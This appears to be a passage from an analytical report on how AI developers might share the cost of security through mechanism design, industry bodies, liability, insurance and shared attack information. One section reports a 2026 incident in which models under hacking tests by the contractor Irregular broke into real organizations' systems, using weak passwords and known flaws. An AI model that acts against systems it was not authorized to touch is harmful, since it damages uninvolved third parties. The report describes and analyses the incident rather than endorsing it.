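Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, compare two ways to deal with the incentive to lie. Edward Clarke published the pivotal mechanism in 1971. Each firm reports its benefit, and an organizer charges it only for the effect of its participation on the others. Take a filter that costs 12 and is worth 4 to Small, 6 to Medium and 7 to Large. It is worth 17 in total, so the group should buy it. Each firm pays the part of the cost that the other two firms' benefits don't cover:

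- Small: the others' benefits are 13, which is more than 12, so it pays nothing.
- Medium: the others' benefits are 11, so it pays 1.
- Large: the others' benefits are 10, so it pays 2.

Medium can't reduce its payment by lying about its benefit. The payment depends on what the other firms report, and if Medium claimed a benefit below 1, the group wouldn't buy the filter. No firm gains by leaving either. If Medium left, the other two wouldn't buy the filter, so Medium would lose a benefit of 6 to save a payment of 1. But the firms pay only 3 of the 12 that the filter costs, and someone else has to provide the remaining 9.

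The externality mechanism needs no outside money. Naghizadeh and Liu adapted it from a 1979 paper by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Each firm proposes a set of prices and how much every firm should invest. The organizer adopts the average of the proposed investments. The prices a firm faces depend on what two other firms proposed, so it can't lower them by lying about its own benefit. A firm also pays a penalty if its proposed investments differ from those of the next firm on the list, and the organizer passes the penalty on to another firm, so the payments always add up to zero.

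Naghizadeh and Liu show that once no firm wants to change its proposal, the investments are best for the group and the payments match Lindahl prices. Firms that benefit a lot from others' investments pay the firms that make them. Naghizadeh and Liu don't show how firms would arrive at such proposals.

Some developers may prefer to leave, though. In the example with A and B, B is better off by 5.76 when it pays its Lindahl price. If B left, A would still buy three units for itself. The defence would work 75% of the time, and B would be better off by 6.75 without paying anything.

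With only two firms, a different split can fix this. B would pay up to 0.45 to stay in the scheme and A up to 3.8, which together cover the cost of 4. This works because the scheme ends if either firm leaves. With three or more firms, the others can continue to cooperate after one leaves, and the firm that left still benefits.

### Why no scheme always works

Suppose each of three firms can make one unit of defence at a cost of 10, and each unit is worth 6 to every firm, including the one that makes it. No firm would make a unit just for itself, because it would spend 10 to gain 6. But if all three make one, each firm spends 10 and gains 18, leaving it 8 better off.

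Now suppose one firm leaves. The other two keep investing, because a unit that costs 10 is worth 12 to the pair.

| Firms in the scheme | Each member nets | The firm outside nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 8 | – | 24 |
| Two | 2 | 12 | 16 |

Each of the three firms therefore needs to net at least 12 to stay, or 36 in total, but the defence produces only 24. Moving money between the firms can't help, since each of them is tempted to leave. Keeping all three would take at least 12 in outside funding. The pivotal mechanism would take more. When a third firm joins, it raises the gains of the other two by 6 each, so the organizer would pay each firm 12, or 36 in total.

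After one firm leaves, the other two stay, because if another left too, the last would stop investing and all three would net nothing. The likely outcome is a scheme with two members, each of which would rather have been the firm outside.

All three firms are better off in the full scheme than with no scheme, since 8 is more than nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu argue that a firm should instead compare staying with leaving while the others continue, because security is often non-excludable, meaning that a firm can benefit from it without contributing.

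On that basis, Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no scheme of taxes and rewards can guarantee the best level of security, voluntary participation and a balanced budget together, though a scheme may achieve all three in a particular case. Their proof uses two kinds of network in which every scheme can fail.

#### The star network

In a star network, the central firm affects the security of all the others, but each of the others affects only its own security and the central firm's. To illustrate the paper's formulas with invented numbers, suppose there are ten firms, each of which would lose 1,000 without any protection. Each unit of protection costs 100 and removes about 63% of the remaining expected loss.

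The central firm should do all the work, spending about 460, which lowers every firm's expected loss to 10. Left to itself, it would spend about 230, and every firm's expected loss would be 100. The higher spending gives the ten firms a total net saving of about 670.

But the central firm's own costs are about 140 higher inside the scheme than outside it, so it needs at least that much from the other nine. If one of the nine leaves, the central firm spends slightly less, and the leaver's expected loss rises from 10 to 11.1. Each of the nine will therefore pay at most 1.1 to stay, or 10 in total, which leaves 130 uncovered. Each saves 90 because the scheme exists, but it would keep almost all of that saving if it alone left.

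With these formulas, the shortfall appears once there are three firms. A platform such as Hugging Face may be in a similar position to the central firm, because its security protects every developer that publishes there.

#### The weakest link

The other case is a weakest-link defence. Naghizadeh and Liu use a smoothed version, in which a number ρ (rho) sets how closely everyone's risk follows the least protected member's effort. A firm that leaves spends less on protection, but its own expected loss doubles. With N identical firms, every balanced scheme fails if

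N > e^ρ × 2^(1 − ρ)

When ρ is 1, each firm's weakness adds to everyone's risk, and any scheme fails with three or more firms. When ρ is 5, a scheme can work for nine firms but not ten. When ρ is 10, the limit is 43. So the closer a defence is to a true weakest link, the larger the group that can share its cost, because a firm that neglects its own protection also harms itself. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so this counterexample may not apply to them. But developers differ, and one with little to lose may care less about its own protection.

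#### What happens after a firm leaves

Naghizadeh and Liu also studied defences that depend on a weighted total of everyone's effort. Both mechanisms always fail when firms are alike and each firm's own effort protects it more than another firm's does. The shortfall shrinks as firms become less dependent on each other, but such firms already protect themselves nearly enough, so a scheme has less to add.

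A scheme can succeed when firms depend more on each other's efforts than on their own, which Naghizadeh and Liu describe as an exchange of favours. Pooled attack reports may be an example, because a developer already knows about the attacks it has seen and learns more from other developers' reports.

Whether the exchange lasts depends on what happens after a firm leaves. Take three firms with the same losses and costs as in the star network, and suppose that a firm's own effort protects it half as much as another firm's. Inside the scheme, each firm's total cost is 169. If one firm leaves, there are two stable outcomes:

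- The other two continue to invest. The leaver does nothing and its cost falls to 27.
- The other two stop investing and rely on the leaver. It has to protect itself and its cost rises to 522.

Naghizadeh and Liu expect that firms that deal with each other repeatedly could meet all three conditions by choosing the outcome that is worse for the leaver. When each unit costs 10, the two remaining members could threaten to stop investing, which would give the leaver nothing instead of 12. But carrying out the threat would cost each remaining member 2, so a firm that wants to leave may not believe it.

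### Shutting out firms that don't pay

A licensed filter gives members a cheaper way to deter firms from leaving, because its owner can refuse to supply firms that don't pay. Suppose the members can also withhold the units of defence that cost 10 each. A firm that leaves then nets nothing instead of 12, so all three prefer to stay and net 8. The scheme could charge each firm up to 8 for running costs without giving it a reason to leave.

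Most defences are only partly excludable. The members of a testing club can keep its attack patterns from outsiders, but they can't keep outsiders from benefiting if criminals get discouraged or legislators become less anxious. Suppose members can withhold a share s of what each unit is worth to an outsider. A firm that leaves then nets 12 × (1 − s), and it stays if

12 × (1 − s) ≤ 8

This holds when s is at least one third. So a club may be able to keep its members even if most of the benefit reaches non-members, provided the part it can withhold is valuable enough.

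A rule that excludes firms that don't pay causes no loss as long as every firm pays. If one firm stays out anyway, the two members still net only 2 each, and the excluded firm nets nothing. Letting it use the defence for free would have given it 12 at no cost to the members, so exclusion lowers the total from 16 to 4. The public may lose too, since the excluded developer's model is easier to misuse.

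A licence fee can have the same effect on a small developer. Suppose a filter costs 12 and is worth 2 to one firm, 7 to another and 9 to a third. If the fee is 4 each, the first firm won't buy a licence, and the other two have to pay 6 each. All three would be better off if the first paid 1 and the others 5.5 each, but then the others would also have a reason to claim the filter is worth little to them. Charging by revenue may be a sensible compromise, because revenue is a rough guide to what a firm has at stake and is harder to misstate than the filter's value to the firm.

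Excluding a firm can also hurt the members directly. Suppose an unprotected developer's model does 3 units of damage to each of the other two. If they exclude it, each nets −1, but if they let it use the defence for free, each nets 2. They would be foolish to carry out their threat, and the outsider may well guess this. So the threat of exclusion is least credible when one firm's weakness endangers the rest, which is when a common defence is most useful.

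Finally, members may compete with the firm that wants to join. They can set a high fee or strict entry conditions to keep it out, and say the reason is safety.

### Who pays for common safety work now

Leading AI developers already fund some work together through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum says Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes advice on safety practices and runs a channel for members to share information about threats.

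Members' fees pay for the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission*, which gives no amounts. Its *Membership* requires firms to support the Forum financially for at least three years. This prevents a member from leaving as soon as the others have paid for something useful, but a developer can still choose never to join.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. These totals would fit an equal fee of $500,000 from four members in the first year and six in the second. The Forum's *Form 990*, a tax filing, also shows that someone owed it $500,000 at the end of one year. But the equal fee is a guess from round numbers, and members could be paying different amounts.

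If fees are equal, Google pays the same as Anthropic. That probably matters little, since $500,000 is trivial for any of these companies and an equal fee saves them from arguing about who benefits most. The Forum's 2025 revenue was 3% of the $100 million in model credits that Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing. How the cost is divided would matter more if the common budget were $300 million.

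Developers can use the Forum's published advice without joining, but only members can use its information channel, which gives developers a reason to join and help pay for the rest of its work. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a congressional subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, still listed the same six members in June. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among them.

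The AI Safety Fund pays for independent research with money from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding members and from funders outside the industry: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gave the initial total as over $10 million, but did not separate company contributions from philanthropic ones. The annual report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

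Philanthropists can cover the kind of shortfall that Naghizadeh and Liu describe, although nobody has shown that the companies would have refused to pay the whole amount. Much of the research is also hard to keep from firms that didn't pay for it. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help with problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use it. The annual report doesn't list Amazon or Meta among the fund's supporters, but they can benefit from the test as much as the four companies that it does list. (They may have supported other research through their Forum fees.)

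Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a more ambitious organization. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-backed standards body, and on 15 September OpenAI said it was working on one with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

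Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Neither Stan's account nor the longer Chinese one by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a budget or explains how the companies would share the cost.

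The cost will depend heavily on whether the body tests models itself, which its planners haven't decided, according to 李. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the planners think it lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models. If the new body only writes standards, it may need little more money than the Forum does, and taxpayers will continue to fund the government's tests. If it runs its own tests, the companies will have to decide whether a firm that releases ten models a year should pay more than one that releases two.

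They also have to decide who belongs. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, so they can't avoid its fees by leaving. No such law applies to AI developers, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. If common standards make governments less likely to restrict the whole industry, Meta will benefit without paying. The new body could gain some leverage over outsiders if large customers required models to be checked by its certified auditors. But some people in the industry already worry that its standards will become a barrier for competitors, especially developers of open models, and such a requirement would raise that barrier.

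## Liability, insurance and contracts

Liability is harder for a developer to avoid than a voluntary scheme, which it can decline to join. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its weak safeguards do to others has a financial reason to prevent that damage, even without a subsidy.

### What liability would change

Kunreuther and Heal consider a rule that makes an airline pay for any damage its bags do to another airline. An airline that doesn't screen then expects to lose pL on its own planes and to owe qL for the other's, so it screens when

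c < (p + q)L

With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, the rule changes the highest cost at which an airline will screen:

| Rule | Highest cost at which an airline screens |
|---|---|
| No liability, and the other airline doesn't screen | 180 |
| No liability, and the other airline screens | 200 |
| Liability for damage to the other airline | 300 |

Screening is best for the two airlines together if it costs up to 280, so liability ends the prisoner's dilemma. If screening costs 240, an airline that stopped would save 240 but expect to lose 300 under liability.

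The rule leads to slightly too much screening. If screening costs each airline 290, both screen and pay 580 between them, although they would lose only 560 if neither did. The formula adds the two kinds of loss together without allowing for overlap. There is a 2% chance that a plane would carry both a bomb of its own and a transferred one, and the second would do no further damage. This overlap accounts for the difference between 280 and 300.

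*Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* (Kunreuther and Muermann, 2007) finds the same tendency when owners can choose how much protection to buy. In its model, a fire in one of two apartments always spreads to the other. Suppose each owner has a 20% chance of starting a fire and would lose 1,000. Cutting one owner's chance by a percentage point reduces the pair's combined expected loss by 16. That owner's own expected saving is 8 without liability and 18 with it. The extra 2 is a loss shifted to the neighbour in cases where fires would have started in both apartments. If each owner's chance of starting a fire is only 1%, the combined saving is 19.8, and the owner's own saving is 9.9 without liability and 19.9 with it. Liability therefore gives owners almost exactly the right incentive to prevent rare disasters.

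Liability can also cover harm to the public. If an accident has a 20% chance of costing a developer 1,000 and the public 4,000, a developer liable for both losses would pay up to 1,000 to prevent it, instead of the 200 it would pay if it bore only its own loss. But a firm can't lose more than it owns, so a developer with only 2,000 would pay at most 400. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes.

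### Proving whose failure it was

After the Pan Am bombing, forensic experts took many months to work out which bag had held the bomb and where it came from. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that, given the cost of disputes over where a bomb came from, it is better for each airline to bear its own losses unless somebody was clearly negligent. They cite a similar New York ruling on fires, under which a person who carelessly sets fire to a building owes damages to its owner but not to the owners of other buildings that the fire reaches.

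The Hugging Face breach was easy to trace to a developer because OpenAI identified its own models within five days of the disclosure. Tracing is much harder when a criminal combines several models. For example, an attacker might use one model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, a second to write code that exploits it and a third to write emails that trick the staff. Each developer would have records of only one step, which may look innocent by itself. If one of the models ran on the attacker's own computer, its developer would have no records of the attack.

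Complete records wouldn't settle who should pay. Suppose the hospital loses $9 million, and a filter on any one of the three models would have prevented the loss.

- If the court splits the loss equally, each developer owes $3 million. None of them will install a filter that costs $4 million, although it would save $9 million.
- If each developer owes the full $9 million, one of them will install a filter, but it may not be the one that can do so most cheaply.
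- If the attacker could have replaced any of the models with another, each developer can truthfully say that its own filter would have made no difference. A court that accepts this from all three leaves the hospital with nothing.

Strict liability removes one of these disputes, because the victim has to prove that the developer caused the harm but not that it was careless. Under the more usual negligence rule, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that courts often judge this by comparing the developer with the rest of its industry. If no developer monitors its models during tests, a court may not find any of them negligent for failing to do so. The standard then gives the worst firms a reason to improve, but not the best ones.

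### Separate insurers and a single one

Insurers could reward safeguards with lower premiums, but an insurer saves only on the claims it would have paid itself. Suppose airlines A and B insure their own planes with different companies. If neither screens, each insurer expects claims of 280. If A starts screening, its expected loss falls to 100, and its insurer can cut the premium by 180. B's expected loss also falls, from 280 to 200, but that saving goes to B's insurer. If screening costs 185, A won't do it, even though it would save the two insurers a total of 260.

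A single company that insured both airlines would collect all the savings from screening. It could make screening a condition of cover, and because its expected claims would then fall by 560, it could cut each premium by up to 280. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a cut of pL, or 200, which is enough when screening costs 185. If screening cost 240, the insurer would have to offer a larger cut, but it could still afford one.

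Kunreuther and Muermann describe a 1996 study in which Thomas von Ungern-Sternberg compared fire insurance in nineteen Swiss cantons that had a state monopoly and seven where insurers competed. The monopolies charged 70% less for very similar policies, spent substantially more on preventing fires and had much lower rates of damage. Some of the price difference may have come from savings on advertising and sales, and a private monopoly might have kept the savings for itself.

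Competing insurers would get the same result only if they all required protection. If only one did, it would still pay for fires that spread from its rivals' clients, so it would have to charge its own clients for that risk even though they had taken precautions.

All this assumes that the insurer can see what its clients do. If it can't, insurance may make them less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. Kunreuther and Heal warn that insurance may lead airlines to stop screening, even if all of them would have screened without it. The usual remedy is a deductible, the first part of a loss that the client pays itself.

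Deductibles can also help with spillovers. Kunreuther and Muermann's model has no moral hazard, because insurers can see how much protection each client buys, but clients still buy too little. A deductible gives them another reason to avoid losses, which also protects their neighbours. The deductible increases protection only if each client's own chance of starting a fire is below about 29%, which should be true of most insured risks. A regulator would have to impose it, because any insurer could win customers by offering full cover.

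### Firms that insure one another

Developers could pool their risk without an insurance company by agreeing to pay part of one another's losses. Zhao and colleagues, as summarized by La, found that such pools can correct overinvestment in security but not underinvestment. Two of the filters from earlier sections show why.

The first filter costs 8, saves its owner 10 and shifts 5 in attack losses onto another developer. The owner buys it, although the two developers together lose 3. If each developer pays a third of the other's losses, the owner keeps two thirds of its saving, or 6.7, and pays a third of the losses it shifts, or 1.7. Its benefit before paying for the filter is then 5, the same as the pair's combined benefit, so it no longer buys the filter at 8.

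The second filter costs 6 and saves each developer 4. With the same pool, its owner keeps 2.7 of its own saving and gains 1.3 from the other's, which again makes 4, and the total would be the same if they shared half or all of their losses. The owner therefore turns the filter down with or without the pool. Worse, if a filter saves its owner 4 and protects nobody else, the pool reduces its value to the owner to 2.7.

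Pooling helps with underinvestment only when a safeguard protects other members more than its owner. Better monitoring of OpenAI's tests might have been such a safeguard if Hugging Face had been in the pool.

La also reports that a company that runs security for several firms can take the spillovers between them into account. Firms want to outsource their security only when there are few firms, so this arrangement might suit the leading AI developers. But those developers may be less willing to let an outsider run the systems that hold their most valuable secrets.

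### When insurers make their clients safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from the compulsory insurance he proposes. The company did not fund the research.

Trout finds that insurers have sometimes succeeded in reducing harm and sometimes failed. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer. Insurance against oil spills and leaks from storage tanks seems to have reduced the harm from them, but insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased pollution. Some cyber insurers have made matters worse by hiring lawyers who hide damaging information, because an insurer saves money when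 its client loses fewer lawsuits, even if the client does no less harm.

The paper identifies several conditions that favour success:

| Condition | Why it helps | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A few large clients | Each is worth inspecting closely | Met |
| Very large possible claims | The insurer can't afford to wait and learn from losses | Met only if policies cover catastrophes |
| One specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which its clients own | It keeps the benefit of its research and inspections | Not met |
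| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm is a better investment than fighting claims | Little case law so far |
| Dangers that someone has already thought of | The insurer can estimate them, even without much data | Partly met |

Trout expects the third condition to matter most for safety research, because research costs the same however many firms use the results. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would reduce expected claims by $10 million at each of eight developers. Neither a single developer nor an insurer covering two of them would pay for it, but an insurer covering all eight would gain a net $30 million. Competing insurers would also worry that a rival will wait for the results, then offer the newly safer clients a lower premium. Even a sole insurer would mostly fund work on its clients' existing products, so it wouldn't replace public grants for more speculative research.

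The case is weaker for deliberate misuse. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers have so far struggled with displacement and with underinvestment by firms whose security depends on one another's. Premiums may not encourage better safeguards either. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose objections Trout discusses, expect insurers to set prices by crude measures such as a company's size and sector. A large developer might then release fewer products, but installing a better filter wouldn't lower its premium. An insurer can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, just as cyber insurers require clients to use more than a password to log in.

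Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear by itself. Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, so $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. Ordinary cyber cover costs 0.05–0.5%. There might be no offers of catastrophe cover above $500 million.

Trout therefore proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Developers couldn't buy it from their own subsidiaries, because a company that insures itself learns nothing from the premium. Governments would encourage them to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a joint company if the developers didn't. He thinks requiring many firms to carry about $100 million each would achieve much less, because insurers would exclude catastrophes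 if they could and large developers would insure themselves.

### Nuclear reactors as a test

American nuclear power has most of what Trout recommends. Power companies in the 1950s were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It required operators to carry insurance, directed claims to them and provided government money for larger accidents. Insurers responded by forming a joint company, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for the ones it considers risky.

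In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. Since January 2024 each site has needed $500 million of private cover. For each reactor, an operator can also owe up to about $158 million per accident, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15 billion.

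The operator that causes an accident owes the same contribution as every other operator. Preventing one saves it only about 1% of what the second layer would have paid, though it would also avoid losing its reactor. The other operators together have more at stake, so the pool gives them a strong reason to inspect it. But they set up an inspection body only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, not in 1975. The accident caused a public and regulatory backlash against the whole industry.

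The new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Operators also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only institute members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but it once brought about the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damning information to the government's nuclear regulator.

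The insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident records showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

AI developers differ from reactor operators in ways that weaken the comparison. A meltdown can be traced to a particular reactor, but a court might never find out which model helped an attacker. Reactors also change more slowly than AI models, so last year's inspection is still informative. The institute can rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant, but no American regulator has similar power over AI models. The pool also could not cover a developer that released an open-weight model and later went bankrupt.

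A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

### What current policies and laws cover

AI insurance is very different from the nuclear model. By late 2025, Trout's employer and three other start-ups, Armilla, Testudo and AiShelter, were selling AI insurance, as were the large insurers Chubb and Munich Re. Trout says their products cover small and medium product accidents. Such insurance might pay when a chatbot invents a refund policy, but not when a model helps to shut down a power grid. Some developers also promise to defend business customers against copyright claims.

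General insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company that assumes its existing policy covers damage by its AI agents could therefore find that damage excluded when the policy is next renewed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closer to strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof too difficult. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so Hugging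 Face couldn't have used the directive to recover its repair costs.

### Contracts that require safeguards

A firm that sells something other firms need can require them to adopt safeguards without waiting for a court or an insurer. Kunreuther and Heal, for example, propose that airlines refuse transferred bags from rivals that don't screen them. They add that a single airline could do this alone by telling passengers which carriers' bags it won't accept, and that a seal of approval could win business for the airlines that earn it.

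Refusing to deal with a careless company works like a fine equal to the business it loses. But AI developers don't hand bags to one another as airlines do, so a careless developer usually loses nothing when a rival refuses to deal with it. Cloud companies have more leverage. They could require any developer testing a model's hacking skills on their computers to monitor the test and run it without internet access, and reserve the right to suspend the account if it didn't. A platform such as Hugging Face could set similar terms for developers that publish there. But a developer with its own data centres can ignore a cloud company's terms. The largest cloud companies also build models, so a smaller rival might reasonably suspect that the terms had more to do with competition than with safety.

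The terms developers set for using their models mostly protect others from the customer. Developers can forbid hacking and reserve certain abilities for vetted users, but most customers have no comparable power to make a developer monitor its own tests. A very large customer could insist on such monitoring or on proof of insurance.

Someone has to check compliance with all these terms. Kunreuther and Heal suggest combining private inspections with insurance, so that firms write their own safety plans and an outsider verifies them. A good report could lower the firm's premium and show customers that it keeps its promises. The inspector needs some independence from the firm, because it may be lenient if it relies on the firm for its next contract. This is less of a problem for the nuclear institute, since the other operators would help pay for anything it missed.

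Government testing won't fill the gap soon. The Trump administration told developers in August that its planned testing of advanced models would be voluntary and would exempt open-weight models, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026).

### Four developers and one contractor

Outside testing can itself go wrong. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests models' hacking skills for several developers by having the models try to break into mock systems. It left some of these tests connected to the open internet, and the models broke into real systems instead.

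| Developer | Disclosure in 2026 | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Entered the systems of three organizations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a real website with the same name as the invented target |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or published passwords |

(These breaches are separate from the one at Hugging Face.)

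Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that Anthropic's models had been told that the exercises were simulated and had no internet access, so they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Google gave TechRadar a similar account, reported in *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, and added that its model had stopped in all three cases.

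Irregular says that all four disclosures concern the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that they are therefore about managing a supplier rather than about four developers losing control of four models. That is largely right, though the open connection would have mattered less if the models had been worse at hacking.

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas OpenAI described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. This difference affects who should pay. Irregular could have prevented every breach by checking its test network. Suppose a thorough check costs $1 million and would save each of the four developers $400,000 in expected claims. No developer would pay for it alone, but Irregular would if it had to cover all the claims, because the check would save it $1.6 million. Irregular could also divide the cost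 among its clients.

But a small contractor like Irregular may not be able to pay for a serious breach, and making it solely responsible would give its clients less reason to watch their own models. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing records of 141,006 test runs, which somebody could have checked earlier. The companies whose systems the models entered could have used better passwords, but they hadn't agreed to take part in the tests and shouldn't have to bear their cost.

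A sensible rule would make the developer pay the victim, then let the developer recover money from Irregular to the extent that Irregular was at fault. The victim would need to identify only the model that broke in, and the developer would have a reason to choose its contractors carefully and insist that they carry insurance. Nuclear law similarly directs claims to the operator of a reactor rather than to its suppliers.

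Four separate insurers would each have paid for only one developer's breaches, and might not have thought it worthwhile to inspect Irregular, the contractor all four developers shared. A single insurer would have had a strong reason to inspect it, but would have faced four large claims at once if the breaches had been serious.

Liability could slow disclosure, since an early admission helps anyone who wants to sue. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July and contacted the affected organizations, but Google's involvement became public only in September. Contracts could set a deadline for telling victims and require the contractor to warn all its clients as soon as one test goes wrong. In August Irregular said it was writing a white paper on how to run such tests safely. Developers that use other contractors could follow it too.

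## Sharing attack patterns and filters

A contractor that warns all its clients when one test goes wrong is telling them that an attack exists, which is the most basic thing to know about it. Developers can also tell one another how an attack works, share the data or filters that stop it, and pass on what they know about the people behind it.

### What developers can share

| What the sender shares | Cost to the sender | Use to the recipient | Danger if it leaks |
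|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that an attack exists | Very low | Shows where to look | Low |
| The attack pattern | Low once somebody has found the attack | Lets the recipient test its own model and check its fix | High until every affected developer has a fix |
| Training data for a filter | High, because people have to collect and label examples | Lets the recipient train a filter that suits its own model | High if the data includes dangerous answers |
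| A finished filter | High to build, almost nothing to copy | Gives quick protection if it works on the recipient's model | Moderate, because attackers can practise on it |
| Intelligence about attackers | Moderate, mostly investigators' time | Helps to recognize people whom another developer has banned | Moderate, because attackers learn what gave them away |

A developer that hears only that somebody got a rival's model to write hacking tools could spend weeks looking for the technique. If it also received the attack pattern, it might test its own model in an afternoon. But the pattern would also help an attacker, and it stays dangerous until every affected developer has fixed its model. With an open-weight model, that may never happen, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

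A developer that knows the attack pattern may also not need a large set of training data. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Larger datasets still help reduce false alarms. A filter also has to learn what to let through, so a developer that shares only harmful examples may leave the recipient with a filter that blocks too much.

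A developer that receives a finished filter doesn't have to train one, but the filter reflects the sender's judgment of what is dangerous. A company that sells to penetration testers, for example, would have little use for a filter that blocks penetration testing.

Intelligence about attackers is the only item in the table that deals directly with displacement, because it can help the next developer recognize a banned user. But sharing it can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly bans a security researcher and passes on the name, that person could lose access to several models at once.

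### How sharing can reduce spending on security

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms, A and B, that each spend money to prevent a breach and pass on a certain share of what they learn. The simplest version assumes that sharing is free, no information leaks, a breach costs each firm a fixed amount, and neither firm gains customers when the other is breached. If B spends $6 million on security and shares half of what it learns, A gains as much as if it had spent another $3 million itself.

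In their numerical example, A would spend 10 on its own and B would spend 8 (call it millions of dollars). A then shares a quarter of what it learns and B shares half. Each firm still wants the same total protection as before, so it subtracts what it receives from what it spends:

- A's spending = 10 − ½ × B's spending
- B's spending = 8 − ¼ × A's spending

The solution is about 6.86 for A and 6.29 for B. (The paper prints 6.99 for A, but its own formula gives 6.86.) A breach would cost A 432 and B 250, which gives these totals:

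| | A spends | B spends | A's risk of a breach | B's risk of a breach | Total cost, including expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 8 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 29.0 |
| Sharing, with each firm choosing its own spending | 6.86 | 6.29 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 24.1 |
| Sharing, with the best spending for the pair | 6.41 | 8.45 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 23.7 |

Sharing gives both firms the same security for less money here. Both still free-ride, and B in particular should spend more, because A gets half the benefit of its spending. But this underspending costs the pair only about 0.4, whereas sharing saves them 4.9.

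The bigger problem is that each firm would rather receive information than send it. Suppose A stops sharing and B continues. B must then spend the full 8 on its own protection, so A receives the equivalent of 4 instead of 3.1. A can cut its spending to 6, and its total cost falls by almost 0.9, while B's rises by 1.7. A gains by withholding information that would have cost it nothing to send, because B spends more on protection when it gets less help. B then has nothing to gain by continuing, and even the slightest cost of sharing would make it stop as well. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without an added incentive, neither firm will share.

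Sharing can change the level of security under other assumptions about how spending prevents breaches. It helps most when each firm's knowledge makes a separate contribution. In one formula, a firm that would lose 100 in a breach spends 9 without shared information and has a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives information worth 3, it spends 4 and its risk falls to 5%. In a different formula, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%.

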